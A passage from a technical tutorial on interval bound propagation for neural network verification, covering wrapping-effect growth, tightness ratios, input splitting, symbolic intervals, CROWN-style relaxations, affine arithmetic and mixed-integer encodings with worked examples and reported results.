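Interval bounds can diverge even when the true values settle down. Revol (2022), in *Affine Iterations and Wrapping Effect*, gives the example of a digital filter that computes each value from the two before it:

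xₙ = 1.8xₙ₋₁ − 0.9xₙ₋₂ + a nearly constant input.

The values settle near 14 in ordinary arithmetic, but in interval arithmetic the width grows from 0.1 at step 1 to about 117 at step 10 and about 4 × 10¹⁷⁰ at step 500.

The minus sign explains the difference. Subtracting an interval adds its width, so the widths follow

wₙ = 1.8wₙ₋₁ + 0.9wₙ₋₂ + a constant.

If a matrix A describes how the filter's values change, then |A|, the matrix of the absolute values of A's entries, describes how their widths change. Each matrix's long-run growth factor is its *spectral radius*, the size of its largest eigenvalue. The spectral radius is about 0.95 for A, so errors in the values die out, and about 2.2 for |A|, so the widths more than double at every step. Revol credits Rudolf Lohner, who developed one of the standard remedies, with showing how common this pattern is in interval computations.

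The filter resembles a linear network that uses the same weights in every layer. *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations* (Cyranka, Church and Lessard, 2023) reports the same growth in simulated control problems, where it uses interval arithmetic to prove that certain badly behaved solutions exist. Although the intervals started only wide enough to cover rounding errors, one proof over 1,000 time steps needed at least 163 bits of precision, compared with 53 in ordinary double precision.

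For networks, Krukowski and colleagues proved that the growth is exponential in a simple linear model. Each layer is a random orthogonal n × n matrix, and the input box has radius 1. Every row of such a matrix is a random vector of length 1, and the absolute values of its n entries add up to about √(2n/π). One layer therefore multiplies the radius by about that amount, and k layers multiply it by about

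(√(2n/π))ᵏ.

The product of several random orthogonal matrices is also a random orthogonal matrix, so the smallest box around the true outputs has a radius of about √(2n/π) for any number of layers. With n = 100, this radius is about 8, while IBP gives a radius of about 32,000 after five layers.

The theorem is stated for any sequence of orthogonal matrices, but its proof needs them to be random. A matrix that only reorders the coordinates, for example, is orthogonal but doesn't widen the box. The theorem also leaves out activations, so the evidence for ReLU networks is experimental. Krukowski and colleagues computed intervals for the class probabilities of conventionally trained image classifiers at points near the boundary between two classes. Even for fairly small perturbations, IBP's intervals had width 1, which is the full range of possible probabilities. Affine arithmetic, which tracks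 linear relations between neurons, gave much narrower intervals at the same points, so much of IBP's width was overestimation.

### Optimal and layer-wise boxes

We can measure this overestimation by comparing the IBP box with the *optimal box*, the smallest box that contains every output the network gives on the input region. Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023) made this comparison in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* for deep linear networks, which consist of several weight matrices with no activations between them. They have since revised the paper's statements and formalised all of its theoretical results in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof.

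A deep linear network with matrices W₁ to W_L computes the same function as one layer with the matrix W_L⋯W₁. The affine rule is exact for one layer, so applying it to the product gives the optimal box. IBP applies the rule to each matrix in turn. If the vector ε holds the input radii, then

optimal radius = |W_L⋯W₁| ε, IBP radius = |W_L|⋯|W₁| ε.

Both boxes are centred on the network's output at the centre of the input box. They differ only in whether we multiply the matrices before or after taking absolute values.

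With two layers, the weight that connects input j to output i in the merged network is a sum over the hidden neurons k,

Σₖ (W₂)ᵢₖ(W₁)ₖⱼ.

Each term belongs to one path through the network. The optimal box uses the absolute value of the sum, where positive and negative terms can cancel, whereas IBP sums the absolute values. In the rotation example, the two paths from x₂ to the first output have weights 1/2 and −1/2, which sum to 0, but IBP uses |1/2| + |−1/2| = 1.

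Mao and colleagues define the *tightness* τ of an output as

τ = width of the optimal box / width of the IBP box.

The ratio τ lies between 0 and 1, and the IBP bounds are exact when it equals 1. For the ten-layer rotation, τ is 1/32. For the small ReLU network above, the same ratio is 2/4 = 0.5, because the true output range is [0, 2] and IBP gives [0, 4]. Some earlier papers use "tightness" to mean the width of the IBP box rather than this ratio.

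Suppose a deep linear network outputs a logit margin and every input has the same radius ε. As ε grows, the margin at the centre stays fixed, while the radii of the exact and IBP output intervals grow in proportion to ε. The largest ε at which IBP can prove the margin positive is therefore τ times the largest ε at which it is positive. If τ is 0.1 and the margin stays positive up to ε = 0.05, IBP can prove this only up to ε = 0.005.

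For any continuous classifier, optimal bounds on the logit margins are enough to determine robustness, because they equal the true minima. IBP bounds can be looser. Mao and colleagues give the example of a small ReLU network that is robust, with a true worst-case margin of 0.3, but has an IBP bound of −0.6, so IBP cannot certify it.

Even the optimal box contains points that no input produces, and τ does not measure this loss. For a single rotation by 45 degrees, τ is 1, although the optimal box has twice the area of the tilted square. The loss can be large when a network compresses its input. Mao and colleagues studied a linear network that maps data from d dimensions down to k and back again. If the data lie in a suitable k-dimensional subspace, the network reproduces them exactly, but the input box also extends outside that subspace. For a randomly oriented subspace and very large d, the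 optimal output radius is about √(2k/π) times the input radius, and the IBP radius is about 2k/π times the input radius. With k = 50, these factors are about 5.6 and 32.

### When interval bounds are exact

A two-layer linear network has τ = 1 exactly when, for every input j and output i, no two path weights (W₂)ᵢₖ(W₁)ₖⱼ have opposite signs, because otherwise the absolute value of their sum is smaller than the sum of their absolute values.

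Removing the ReLUs from the worked example gives a linear network that violates this condition. Its output is (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁. Both paths from x₁ have weight 1, but the paths from x₂ have weights 1 and −1. The true range is [−2, 2] and IBP gives [−4, 4], so τ is 0.5.

Networks with no negative weights always meet the condition, but they can represent far fewer functions. Negative weights are possible if all path weights between the same two endpoints have the same sign, but this is still a severe restriction. Any two inputs and two outputs are joined by four paths through each hidden neuron. If all the weights connecting them to the hidden neurons are nonzero, the product of the four path weights is positive, because it contains each of the neuron's four connecting weights twice. If τ is also 1, each weight of the merged network has the same sign as its paths, so the product of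 the four merged weights must be positive as well.

Three of the signs therefore determine the fourth. In a merged matrix with d rows and d columns, the signs in one row and one column fix all the others, so only 2d − 1 of the d² signs can be chosen freely. With ten inputs and ten outputs, that is 19 signs out of 100. No two-layer network of this kind can compute x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ with τ = 1, because exactly one of the four merged weights is negative.

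Zero weights can prevent cancellation between paths. If the first layer computes x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ and the second passes each value on unchanged, only one path with nonzero weight joins each input to each output, so nothing cancels and IBP is exact. Exactness is harder to achieve with more layers because many more paths have to agree in sign.

### Random weights

Networks usually start training with random weights, whose random signs make cancellation common. Mao and colleagues calculated τ for a two-layer linear network with d hidden neurons and weights drawn independently from a Gaussian with mean zero.

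Consider the d paths between one input and one output, and suppose for simplicity that all weights have variance 1. The absolute value of a path weight averages 2/π, so IBP's sum averages 2d/π. In the true sum, positive and negative paths largely cancel, and its absolute value averages only about √(2d/π). Dividing the second quantity by the first gives

τ(d) ≈ √(π/(2d)).

The exact expression for τ is √π · Γ((d + 1)/2) / (d · Γ(d/2)), where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. Here τ is the ratio of the two average widths, which can differ from the average of the ratios in individual networks. Quadrupling the number of hidden neurons halves τ. At d = 500, the number of neurons in the second-to-last layer of CNN7, a seven-layer convolutional network common in research on certified training, τ is about 0.056, so the IBP box is about 18 times as wide as the optimal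 one.

The same factor appears in the result for orthogonal layers, where each layer after the first makes the IBP box about √(2n/π) times wider relative to the optimal box. For Gaussian weights, Mao and colleagues proved that a linear network with L layers satisfies

τ ≤ τ(d_min)^⌊L/2⌋,

where d_min is the width of its narrowest hidden layer and ⌊L/2⌋ is L/2 rounded down. Tightness thus falls at least exponentially with depth. With six layers of width 500, it is at most 0.056³ ≈ 0.00018, which makes the IBP box more than 5,000 times too wide. The true factor may be much larger, because the proof groups the layers in pairs and counts the loss once per pair. For six orthogonal layers of the same width, the formula from Krukowski and colleagues gives a factor of about 1.8 million.

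Smaller starting weights do not improve τ, the ratio of the optimal radius to the IBP radius, because multiplying all the weights in a layer by the same number scales both radii equally. Some initialisations keep the IBP box from growing with depth, which makes training more stable, but they do not bring it closer to the optimal box. With one such initialisation, Mao and colleagues found that τ still fell exponentially as they added layers to CNN7, although the loss computed from the IBP bounds changed only slightly. Training against interval bounds can raise τ because it changes the signs and relative sizes of the weights.

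### Tightness in ReLU networks

In a ReLU network, τ depends on the input, and finding the optimal box is generally intractable. But as long as no ReLU switches on or off, the network is a single affine function. Mao and colleagues therefore define a *local tightness*. They run the network on one input, record which ReLUs are on, and remove the neurons that are off. This leaves a linear network plus constants, for which the matrix formulas give both radii.

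In the worked example, local tightness depends on the input. At (0.5, 0) both hidden neurons are on and the output is 2x₁. The true output radius grows twice as fast as the input radius and the IBP radius grows four times as fast, so the local tightness is 0.5. At (0, 0.5) only the first neuron is on. The output is x₁ + x₂ and no terms cancel, so the local tightness is 1. At (−0.5, 0) both neurons are off and both output radii are zero, so the ratio is undefined.

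In a randomly initialised two-layer network, each ReLU is on with probability 1/2, so about half the paths disappear. This has nearly the same effect as halving the width, so for wide networks τ is about √2 ≈ 1.414 times as large as in the linear case. At width 500, τ rises from 0.056 to about 0.079. In simulations on MNIST, Mao and colleagues measured ratios of 1.417 for a fully connected network and 1.423 for a convolutional one, although the theorem does not strictly cover convolutional networks.

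Local tightness is exact for boxes small enough that no ReLU changes state. In larger boxes some ReLUs do change state, so local tightness only approximates the true tightness. Mao and colleagues tested this approximation by computing the true tightness with mixed-integer linear programming, which is exact but slow. They trained two copies of a small three-layer convolutional network, one on PGD images and the other against its IBP bounds.

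On MNIST, with networks trained at ε = 0.05, the average relative error was at most 0.5 percent for radii up to the training value and reached 2.2 percent at ε = 0.1. On CIFAR-10, with networks trained at ε = 0.005, the error stayed below 0.3 percent for the PGD-trained network. For the IBP-trained network, local tightness was consistently about 1.2 percent too high. The paper describes the CIFAR-10 errors as low even at ε = 0.01, which it incorrectly states is larger than 8/255. Since 8/255 is about 0.031, that result does not establish how accurate local tightness is at the larger of the two usual CIFAR-10 radii.

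## Ways to tighten a box and what they cost

Each remedy below keeps some of the information that a box discards, but takes more time or memory. They are easy to compare on the running example, y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with both inputs in [−1, 1]. The true range of y is [0, 2], and IBP gives [0, 4].

### Splitting the input box

The simplest way to tighten the bounds is to split the input box into smaller pieces, run IBP on each piece and combine the output intervals. This works because treating copies of a variable as independent loosens the bounds less when the variable has a narrow range.

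Splitting both input intervals of the running example in half gives four squares. On the square where both inputs lie in [0, 1], x₁ + x₂ lies in [0, 2] and x₁ − x₂ lies in [−1, 1], so y is at most 2 + 1 = 3. No other square gives a higher bound, so the computed maximum falls from 4 to 3. Halving the intervals again gives sixteen squares and a computed maximum of 2.5. With squares of width w, the computed maximum is 2 + w. This exceeds the true maximum of 2 by w because the bound on the first neuron takes x₂ at the top of its interval, while the bound on the second takes it at the bottom.

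Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018) prove a similar result for ReLU networks in *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals*, which introduced the ReluVal verifier. Suppose IBP's output interval is never more than K times as wide as the input box. If we cut every side of a box of width w into N equal parts, each piece gives an output interval at most Kw/N wide. Each interval contains at least one true output, so the union of the intervals extends past the true range by at most Kw/N at either end, or 2Kw/N in total.

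K describes the interval calculation, and it can be much larger than the network's own rate of change. Convergence may therefore be slower than Wang and colleagues expect for networks whose outputs change slowly with their inputs. In the running example, y changes at most twice as fast as the inputs, while K is 4. In a deep network, K can grow with the product of the absolute weight matrices, the same product that makes IBP loose.

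The number of pieces is the main obstacle. The formula in the paper combines only the N pieces along the diagonal of the box, but covering the whole box takes N^d pieces for d inputs. With N = 10, a network with five inputs needs 100,000 pieces. Halving every pixel interval of an MNIST image gives 2⁷⁸⁴ pieces.

Splitting only the inputs that matter produces fewer pieces. In the running example, halving x₂ alone lowers the maximum to 3 with two pieces instead of four, while halving x₁ alone leaves it at 4. The pieces are independent, so GPUs can process them in parallel. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) reports that α,β-CROWN can process tens of thousands at once. For networks with many inputs, a verifier can instead split on whether a ReLU is on or off.

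### Symbolic intervals and ReluVal

ReluVal combines splitting with *symbolic intervals*, which bound a neuron by formulas in the inputs instead of by two numbers. Wang and colleagues illustrate them with a toy steering network that computes

ReLU(2s + 3t) − ReLU(s + t),

where s is the distance to another aircraft, in [4, 6], and t is its angle of approach, in [1, 5]. The output should never exceed 20. IBP bounds the two neurons by [11, 27] and [5, 11], and their difference by [0, 22], which is not enough to prove this.

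Both neurons are always on in this box, so the symbolic pass can keep their formulas. Subtracting one formula from the other gives s + 2t, which lies in [6, 16], and this proves the property. Splitting the interval for t in half also proves it, but only barely. IBP then gives bounds of [2, 16] and [6, 20] on the two halves, which combine to [2, 20].

When a ReLU is unstable, the formulas are harder to keep, so ReluVal sets the neuron's lower bound to 0 and, if the upper formula can be negative, replaces that formula with its largest value. Both neurons in the running example are unstable, so the symbolic pass gives [0, 4], the same as IBP. Splitting the box makes some neurons stable. On the piece with x₁ in [0.5, 1] and x₂ in [0, 0.5], both neurons are on, and the symbolic pass gives the exact maximum of 2, while IBP gives 2.5.

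To choose which input to split, ReluVal bounds the gradient of the output, giving each unstable ReLU a slope between 0 and 1. It then picks the input whose gradient bound times width is largest. In the running example, the gradient lies in [0, 2] for x₁ and in [−1, 1] for x₂, so this rule picks x₁, even though splitting x₁ doesn't help. Kern and colleagues object that neither an input's gradient nor its width is a good estimate of the overestimation it causes. Their own rule adds up each input's effect on the bounds of the unstable neurons. On this small network the two inputs tie under that rule, so it does no better.

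The gradient bounds can also remove the need to split an input. The gradient for x₁ is never negative, so y must be largest at x₁ = 1. At that value the two neurons compute 1 + x₂ and 1 − x₂, both are always on, and their formulas add up to exactly 2. ReluVal uses this monotonicity test.

Wang and colleagues tested ReluVal on the 45 ACAS Xu aircraft collision-avoidance networks, which had also been used to test Reluplex. Each network has five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons. One property requires the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a threshold whenever the other aircraft is distant and much slower. ReluVal checked this property on all 45 networks in about four hours, whereas Reluplex had not finished after five days.

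Wang and colleagues report an average speedup of 200 times for ReluVal over Reluplex across 15 properties, but the difference varied widely. Both tools took roughly 33 hours on one property, while on another ReluVal took a tenth of a second and Reluplex took 43 minutes.

Most of the gain over plain IBP with splitting came from symbolic intervals, which roughly halved the average number of successive splits. Because each further round of splitting can double the number of pieces, this cut the running time by 99.99 percent. The rule for choosing which inputs to split cut the running time by up to 96 percent, and the monotonicity test cut it by about 17 percent.

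These results depend on having few inputs. On an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 512 neurons, ReluVal proved 956 of 1,000 test images robust when each pixel could change by one grey level out of 255, and 721 when each could change by two. The usual radius of 0.1 is about 25 grey levels.

For low-dimensional problems, symbolic intervals have since become much faster. Kern and colleagues treat some unstable neurons as new variables, so that their copies can cancel in later layers. On a single processor thread, their tool solved 178 of 180 ACAS Xu tasks in 53 seconds. Without the new variables, it solved 169 and took 1,391 seconds.

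### Linear relaxation

ReluVal discards most of what it knows about an unstable ReLU. A *linear relaxation* instead encloses the ReLU between two straight lines, so that its bounds remain formulas in the inputs. If the ReLU's input z lies in [l, u], with l negative and u positive, then

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l),

for any slope α between 0 and 1. The upper line joins the ReLU's values at the two ends of the interval.

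In the running example l = −2 and u = 2 for both neurons, so the upper line is z/2 + 1. Therefore

h₁ ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1, h₂ ≤ (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1,

and adding the two gives y ≤ x₁ + 2 ≤ 3. The x₂ terms cancel, which they could not do after IBP had replaced each neuron with [0, 2]. With α = 0 the lower bound on y is 0, so the relaxation gives [0, 3].

*Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) explains that, for one neuron, IBP allows every combination of z in [l, u] and an output in [0, u]. When plotted, these combinations form a rectangle, which has an area of 8 for these neurons. With α = 0, the two lines and the right-hand edge enclose a triangle inside the rectangle with half the area.

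CROWN, a widely used relaxation, sets α to 1 if u is greater than |l| and to 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the lines. To find a lower bound, it works backwards from the output, replacing each ReLU with its lower line where the weight is positive and its upper line where the weight is negative, then multiplying by the previous layer's weights. It repeats this until only the inputs remain, then evaluates the resulting formula once over the input box.

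α-CROWN improves the slopes α by gradient-based optimisation. This cannot lower the maximum of 3 in the running example, which depends only on the upper lines. Splitting can. Four squares give 2.5 and sixteen give 2.25, so the excess is half of IBP's each time. α,β-CROWN combines the two approaches, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) describes relaxation and repeated splitting as its core techniques.

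### Affine and doubleton arithmetic

Affine arithmetic represents each neuron by a single formula with shared noise terms, as a zonotope does. It handles affine layers exactly. For each unstable ReLU, it adds a noise term t in [−1, 1] to cover the error of a linear approximation, which encloses the ReLU between two parallel lines.

For the running example, a common choice is the pair of lines z/2 and z/2 + 1. Each neuron then becomes z/2 + 1/2 + t/2, where t is its own noise term, and the neurons' sum is x₁ + 1 plus two terms of size at most 1/2. The result is [−1, 3]. Both endpoints are lower than IBP's, and the interval is just as wide. Krukowski and colleagues use a flatter slope, here 1/4, which gives [−0.5, 3.5].

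Doubleton arithmetic, which comes from the study of differential equations, keeps two sets of terms. One set tracks the linear effect of the original inputs, and the other stores accumulated errors in a separate, often rotated, coordinate system. A well-chosen coordinate system prevents much of the wrapping that ordinary boxes cause.

Small networks with a single unstable layer understate the benefit of both methods, because wrapping has little chance to build up. In the image-classifier experiments by Krukowski and colleagues, where affine arithmetic gave much narrower intervals than IBP, doubleton arithmetic gave nearly identical ones. They also ran each network on 1,000 random points from the input box and measured the range of the outputs. The true range contains this sampled range and lies within the computed bounds. On medium and large MNIST networks, the affine bounds came close to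 the sampled range, so they must have been nearly exact.

The gap between affine arithmetic and IBP was largest for conventionally trained networks and generally shrank as the perturbation used in IBP training grew. The paper shows widths only on logarithmic plots and compares speeds only in general terms. Affine arithmetic was orders of magnitude faster than doubleton arithmetic on large networks. Doubleton arithmetic takes time that grows with the cube of the widest layer's width, and was unacceptably slow even for a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10.

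### Time and memory compared with IBP

The table gives each method's bounds on the running example and its approximate running time, ignoring constant factors, for a network with d inputs and L layers of n neurons. The number of noise terms is q.

| Method | Bounds on y | Time |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | [0, 4] | n²L |
| IBP on 16 pieces | [0, 2.5] | 16n²L |
| Symbolic intervals, without splitting | [0, 4] | n²dL |
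| Affine arithmetic | [−1, 3] | n²qL |
| CROWN | [0, 3] | n³L² |

CROWN is slow because it needs the bounds l and u for every hidden neuron before it can draw the lines. To get them, it treats each hidden neuron as an output and works back to the inputs. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) estimates that, for a network with L layers of n neurons, this takes about Ln times as long as an ordinary forward pass. With seven layers of 500 neurons, that is about 3,500 forward passes, compared with two for IBP, although a GPU can do much of the work in parallel.

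IBP can do part of this work. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) describes a version of CROWN that starts with an IBP pass to find the stable neurons, then computes tighter bounds only for the unstable ones. CROWN-IBP, a variant that needs less computation, uses IBP for all hidden neurons and works backwards only from the outputs. Zhang and colleagues estimate that with ten classes, this backward pass takes about as much computation as ten forward passes.

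Using IBP for some of CROWN's intermediate bounds can badly loosen the final bounds. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) did this to limit communication when they divided networks between two GPUs. At ε = 0.02, the output bounds moved by between 2.5 and 5.6 on two 256 × 4 networks, and by more than 750 on a 256 × 6 network.

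Memory is often the tighter limit. To bound 1,000 neurons in terms of an earlier layer of 1,000, CROWN stores a million coefficients per input box, compared with 2,000 numbers for IBP. In one of Vorobyov and Ilyushin's tests, CROWN used about 27 gigabytes to process 2,048 input boxes on a network with a single, very wide hidden layer. The weights of that layer take about 4 gigabytes, and its IBP boxes would take about another 4. Faza, Wauters and colleagues (2026) also found that CROWN needed substantially more memory than IBP in the same software library. Their paper, *Direct Interval Propagation Methods using Neural-Network Surrogates for Uncertainty Quantification*, uses networks to approximate engineering simulations.

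Designing the network for interval bounds can narrow the gap in precision without this drawback. *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* (Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff, 2026) subtracts one network from another, both with no negative weights and with increasing activations. Each of the two reaches its minimum and maximum at opposite corners of the input box, so IBP bounds it exactly, and only the subtraction causes overestimation.

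When a function is written as one increasing function minus another, the excess width of its interval bound depends on the choice of the two. The function 1 − |x − 1| has the range [0, 1] for x in [0, 2]. Interval arithmetic gives [−2, 2] if the function is written as x − 2 · max(x − 1, 0), but [−1, 1] if it is written as min(x, 1) − max(x − 1, 0). No such split can give a width below 2, because the function rises by 1 and then falls by 1. Fingerhut and colleagues penalised wide intervals during training and came within 0.5 percent of this kind of limit.

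On deep networks of this design, the interval bounds were tighter than CROWN's, only 5.1 percent wider than α-CROWN's, and orders of magnitude faster to compute. In most tests, the networks' predictions were slightly less accurate than those of ordinary networks. The tests covered small regression problems and simulated physical systems, so they do not show that the design would work for image classifiers.

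### When a tighter method gives a worse bound

Zhang and colleagues trained networks using IBP bounds, then checked the same networks with relaxations that are normally much tighter, which gave worse results than IBP. The table shows verified error on MNIST for a four-layer convolutional network. CAP, the convex adversarial polytope, is an older relaxation that encloses each unstable ReLU between parallel lines.

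| ε | IBP | CROWN | CAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.83% | 7.05% | 8.90% |
| 0.2 | 7.37% | 24.17% | 45.37% |
| 0.3 | 10.68% | 65.26% | 97.77% |
| 0.4 | 16.76% | 99.57% | 99.98% |

At ε = 0.3, IBP certified 89 percent of the test images and CROWN certified 35 percent. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, the difference was smaller, with verified errors of 73.34 percent for IBP and 82.68 percent for CROWN.

One reason a relaxation can give looser bounds than a box is its lower line. A ReLU never outputs a negative number, and IBP's lower bound on that output is never negative either. A lower line with a positive slope drops below zero when z is negative, so the relaxation allows outputs that the neuron cannot produce. CAP's lower line always has a positive slope, and CROWN's does whenever u is greater than |l|. CROWN's rule minimises the area between the lines at each neuron, which may not give the best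 bound on the network's output.

Halving the range of x₂ in the running example shows the effect. If x₂ lies in [0, 1], the first neuron's input lies in [−1, 2], so CROWN gives its lower line a slope of 1. The second neuron's input lies in [−2, 1], so its lower line gets a slope of 0. The lower bound on y is then x₁ + x₂, which can be as low as −1. IBP gives 0 on the same piece, and CROWN also gave 0 before the split. The upper bound still improves, from 3 to about 2.67.

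Splitting can therefore loosen a relaxed bound, which never happens with IBP. Kern and colleagues prevent this by keeping the bounds from before the split wherever they are tighter, for hidden neurons as well as outputs. A verifier can combine CROWN and IBP in the same way. Both are sound, so the true values lie in the overlap of their intervals, which is [0, 2.67] for this piece. The extra IBP pass adds little to the running time.

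## Interval bounds inside exact verifiers

An exact verifier has to handle both states of every unstable ReLU, and each one can double the number of cases. Interval bounds are often too loose to prove robustness by themselves, but they can quickly show that many ReLUs never change state within the input box, which leaves fewer cases to check.

### Encoding a ReLU with a binary variable

One way to verify a network exactly is to write it as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Affine layers and the input box are already linear, so only the ReLUs need a special encoding. Let a be the input of a ReLU, h its output, and z a binary variable, which can only be 0 or 1. If a lies in [l, u], with l negative and u positive, then h = ReLU(a) is equivalent to

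h ≥ 0, h ≥ a, h ≤ uz, h ≤ a − l(1 − z).

Setting z = 0 turns the neuron off. The constraint h ≤ uz becomes h ≤ 0, so h must be 0, and h ≥ a then rules out positive values of a. The remaining constraint, h ≤ a − l, has no effect because a is never below l. Setting z = 1 turns the neuron on. The constraints h ≤ a and h ≥ a give h = a, while h ≤ uz becomes h ≤ u, which has no effect because a is never above u.

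The constants u and −l are *big-M constants*, numbers large enough that a constraint has no effect when the binary variable switches it off. Any sound bounds give a correct encoding, including those from IBP. If l ≥ 0, the neuron is always on and h = a. If u ≤ 0, it is always off and h = 0. In both cases the neuron is stable and needs no binary variable. A solver can minimise each logit margin subject to these constraints.

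### How loose bounds enlarge the search

Mixed-integer solvers start with an easier problem, in which each z can take any value between 0 and 1. This leaves an ordinary linear program, whose solution is a sound bound on the exact answer. For a given a, the limit uz rises with z, while a − l(1 − z) falls because l is negative. The largest possible h is where the two limits meet:

uz = a − l(1 − z), so z = (a − l)/(u − l) and h = u(a − l)/(u − l).

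This is the upper line of the linear relaxation in the previous section. At a = 0 the true output is 0, but with l = −2 and u = 2 the relaxation allows h = 1. With l = −4 and u = 4 it allows h = 2, so doubling both bounds doubles the error.

If the relaxed problem doesn't settle the question, the solver chooses an unstable neuron and creates two subproblems, one with z = 0 and one with z = 1. It relaxes the other binary variables in each subproblem and keeps splitting wherever the bound is still too loose. This procedure is called *branch and bound*.

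Suppose we want to prove that y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) never exceeds 4 when both inputs lie in [−1, 1]. With the correct bounds of −2 and 2 on each ReLU's input, the relaxation gives y ≤ 3, and the proof needs no branching. If a looser method gave bounds of −4 and 4, the relaxation would allow y = 5, and the solver would have to split the first neuron. The maximum is then 3 when that neuron is off and 4 when it is on, so the proof takes three linear programs instead of one. In a large network, the extra splits can multiply at every level of the search.

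### Progressive tightening

IBP gives exact bounds for the first layer, but its bounds usually get looser in later layers. *Optimisation-based bound tightening* finds narrower bounds by solving two optimisation problems for each neuron, one to maximise its input and one to minimise it, subject to the constraints for all earlier layers. Relaxing the binary variables makes each problem a linear program. Keeping them binary gives the exact range, but the solving time can grow exponentially with the number of unstable neurons in earlier layers.

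Even linear programs can take a lot of computation when there are many to solve. A network with 4,804 ReLUs could need up to 9,608 of them for each image, and those for deeper neurons contain more constraints. Tsay (2026), in *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models*, notes that these methods often scale poorly, although relaxing the problems or breaking them into parts can reduce the computation. This is a particular concern for neural network controllers that run over many time steps, since bounds must pass through every step. Sosnin and Tsay (2024), in *Scaling Mixed-Integer Programming for Certification of Neural Network Controllers Using Bounds Tightening*, compare several strategies for this setting by their tightness and the computation they require.

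In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) reduced the number of linear programs to solve with *progressive tightening*. Their verifier, MIPVerify, first bounds each neuron with interval arithmetic. If the interval shows that the neuron is stable, the verifier stops, because narrower bounds would not change the neuron's encoding. Otherwise it solves a linear program for the upper bound and, if that bound is still positive, another for the lower bound. In the first layer it uses only interval arithmetic.

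The same procedure can go on to compute exact bounds for neurons that the linear programs leave unstable. An exact solver can also stop early and return the best bound it has proved so far. But Tjeng and colleagues stopped at linear programs in their experiments.

They tested the method on a small convolutional MNIST classifier at ε = 0.1, removing one feature of the verifier at a time. The table gives average times per image.

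| Version | Computing bounds | Solving | Search nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 3.44 s | 0.08 s | 1.9 |
| Linear programs without intervals first | 7.66 s | 0.11 s | 1.9 |
| Bounds for all valid images, not just the ε-box | 1.49 s | 56.47 s | 650 |
| Same constant M for both bounds | 4,465 s | 133 s | 1,279 |

Starting with interval bounds cut the total time from 7.77 to 3.52 seconds. The average number of search nodes stayed the same because the verifier still computed tighter bounds wherever they could matter.

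The other two changes loosened the constants in the encoding. The third row uses bounds that hold for every image with pixel values between 0 and 1. These bounds took about an hour to compute, which the table doesn't include, and the verifier could then reuse them for each test image, but solving took about 700 times as long. In the last row, −M and M replace l and u, where M is the larger of −l and u. This substitution, which several earlier verifiers also used, raised the average total time to more than an hour per image.

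The number of unstable ReLUs also predicted solving time better than network size did. Tjeng and colleagues compared two MNIST networks with the same 4,804 ReLUs. One, trained using a convex relaxation, had 121 unstable ReLUs per image on average and took 3.5 seconds. The other, trained on images perturbed by PGD, had 546 and took 136 seconds. A network with only 500 ReLUs took 312 seconds, because about 298 of them were unstable and the bounds could not rule out any of the wrong classes.

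With these techniques, Tjeng and colleagues computed the exact robustness of an MNIST classifier at ε = 0.1 for the first time. They found a misclassified image within the allowed distance for 4.38 percent of the test set and proved robustness for the rest. PGD had found such images for only 4.11 percent. Checking the full test set took about ten hours on eight processor cores.

### Intermediate bounds in branch and bound

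Many current verifiers, including α,β-CROWN, run branch and bound themselves instead of passing the whole problem to a mixed-integer solver. Splitting a ReLU adds the constraint a ≤ 0 to one subproblem and a ≥ 0 to the other.

The intermediate bounds l and u determine the relaxation of every hidden neuron, so they affect every subproblem. Each split restricts the possible inputs, which could tighten the bounds throughout the network. But hidden neurons typically outnumber the outputs by several orders of magnitude, and recomputing all their bounds after every split takes too long. According to *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025), existing verifiers compute intermediate bounds once, before the first split, and then concentrate on improving the output bound.

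Because a search may reuse these bounds in millions of subproblems, modern verifiers usually spend more time at the start and compute them by linear relaxation instead of IBP. Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, measured how much precision intervals would lose on an MNIST network with three hidden layers at ε = 0.1. The table compares the average number of ReLUs that remain unstable under interval bounds with the number under the tighter bounds from MIPVerify.

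| Hidden layer | Interval bounds | MIPVerify |
|---|---|---|
| First | 61.1 | 61.1 |
| Second | 188.4 | 185.3 |
| Third | 70.0 | 31.7 |

Intervals were exact in the first layer and nearly as good as MIPVerify in the second, but in the third they more than doubled the count. Xiao and colleagues recovered much of this loss, reducing the third-layer count to 43.4, by merging affine layers across neurons that are always on, which lets repeated inputs cancel. Merging requires multiplying whole weight matrices, so it takes more time and memory than IBP.

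These verifiers still use interval arithmetic to bound the first layer and to find stable neurons quickly. The last step of CROWN also uses it, applying the centre and radius rule to evaluate each neuron's linear formula over the input box.

### Clipping the input box

Zhou and colleagues use that last step to update intermediate bounds during the search. The linear formulas for the hidden neurons remain valid on any smaller box, so a verifier can store them and re-evaluate them whenever the box shrinks. For one network with three hidden layers and 800 to 1,600 unstable neurons, re-evaluating them took 0.3 seconds per subproblem, compared with 10 seconds for computing all the bounds from scratch.

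Clip-and-Verify shrinks the box using linear constraints that the search has already produced. In the running example, suppose we want to prove that y never exceeds 2.5. The relaxation gives y ≤ x₁ + 2, which proves the property wherever x₁ ≤ 0.5. We can therefore discard that part of the range, leaving x₁ in [0.5, 1].

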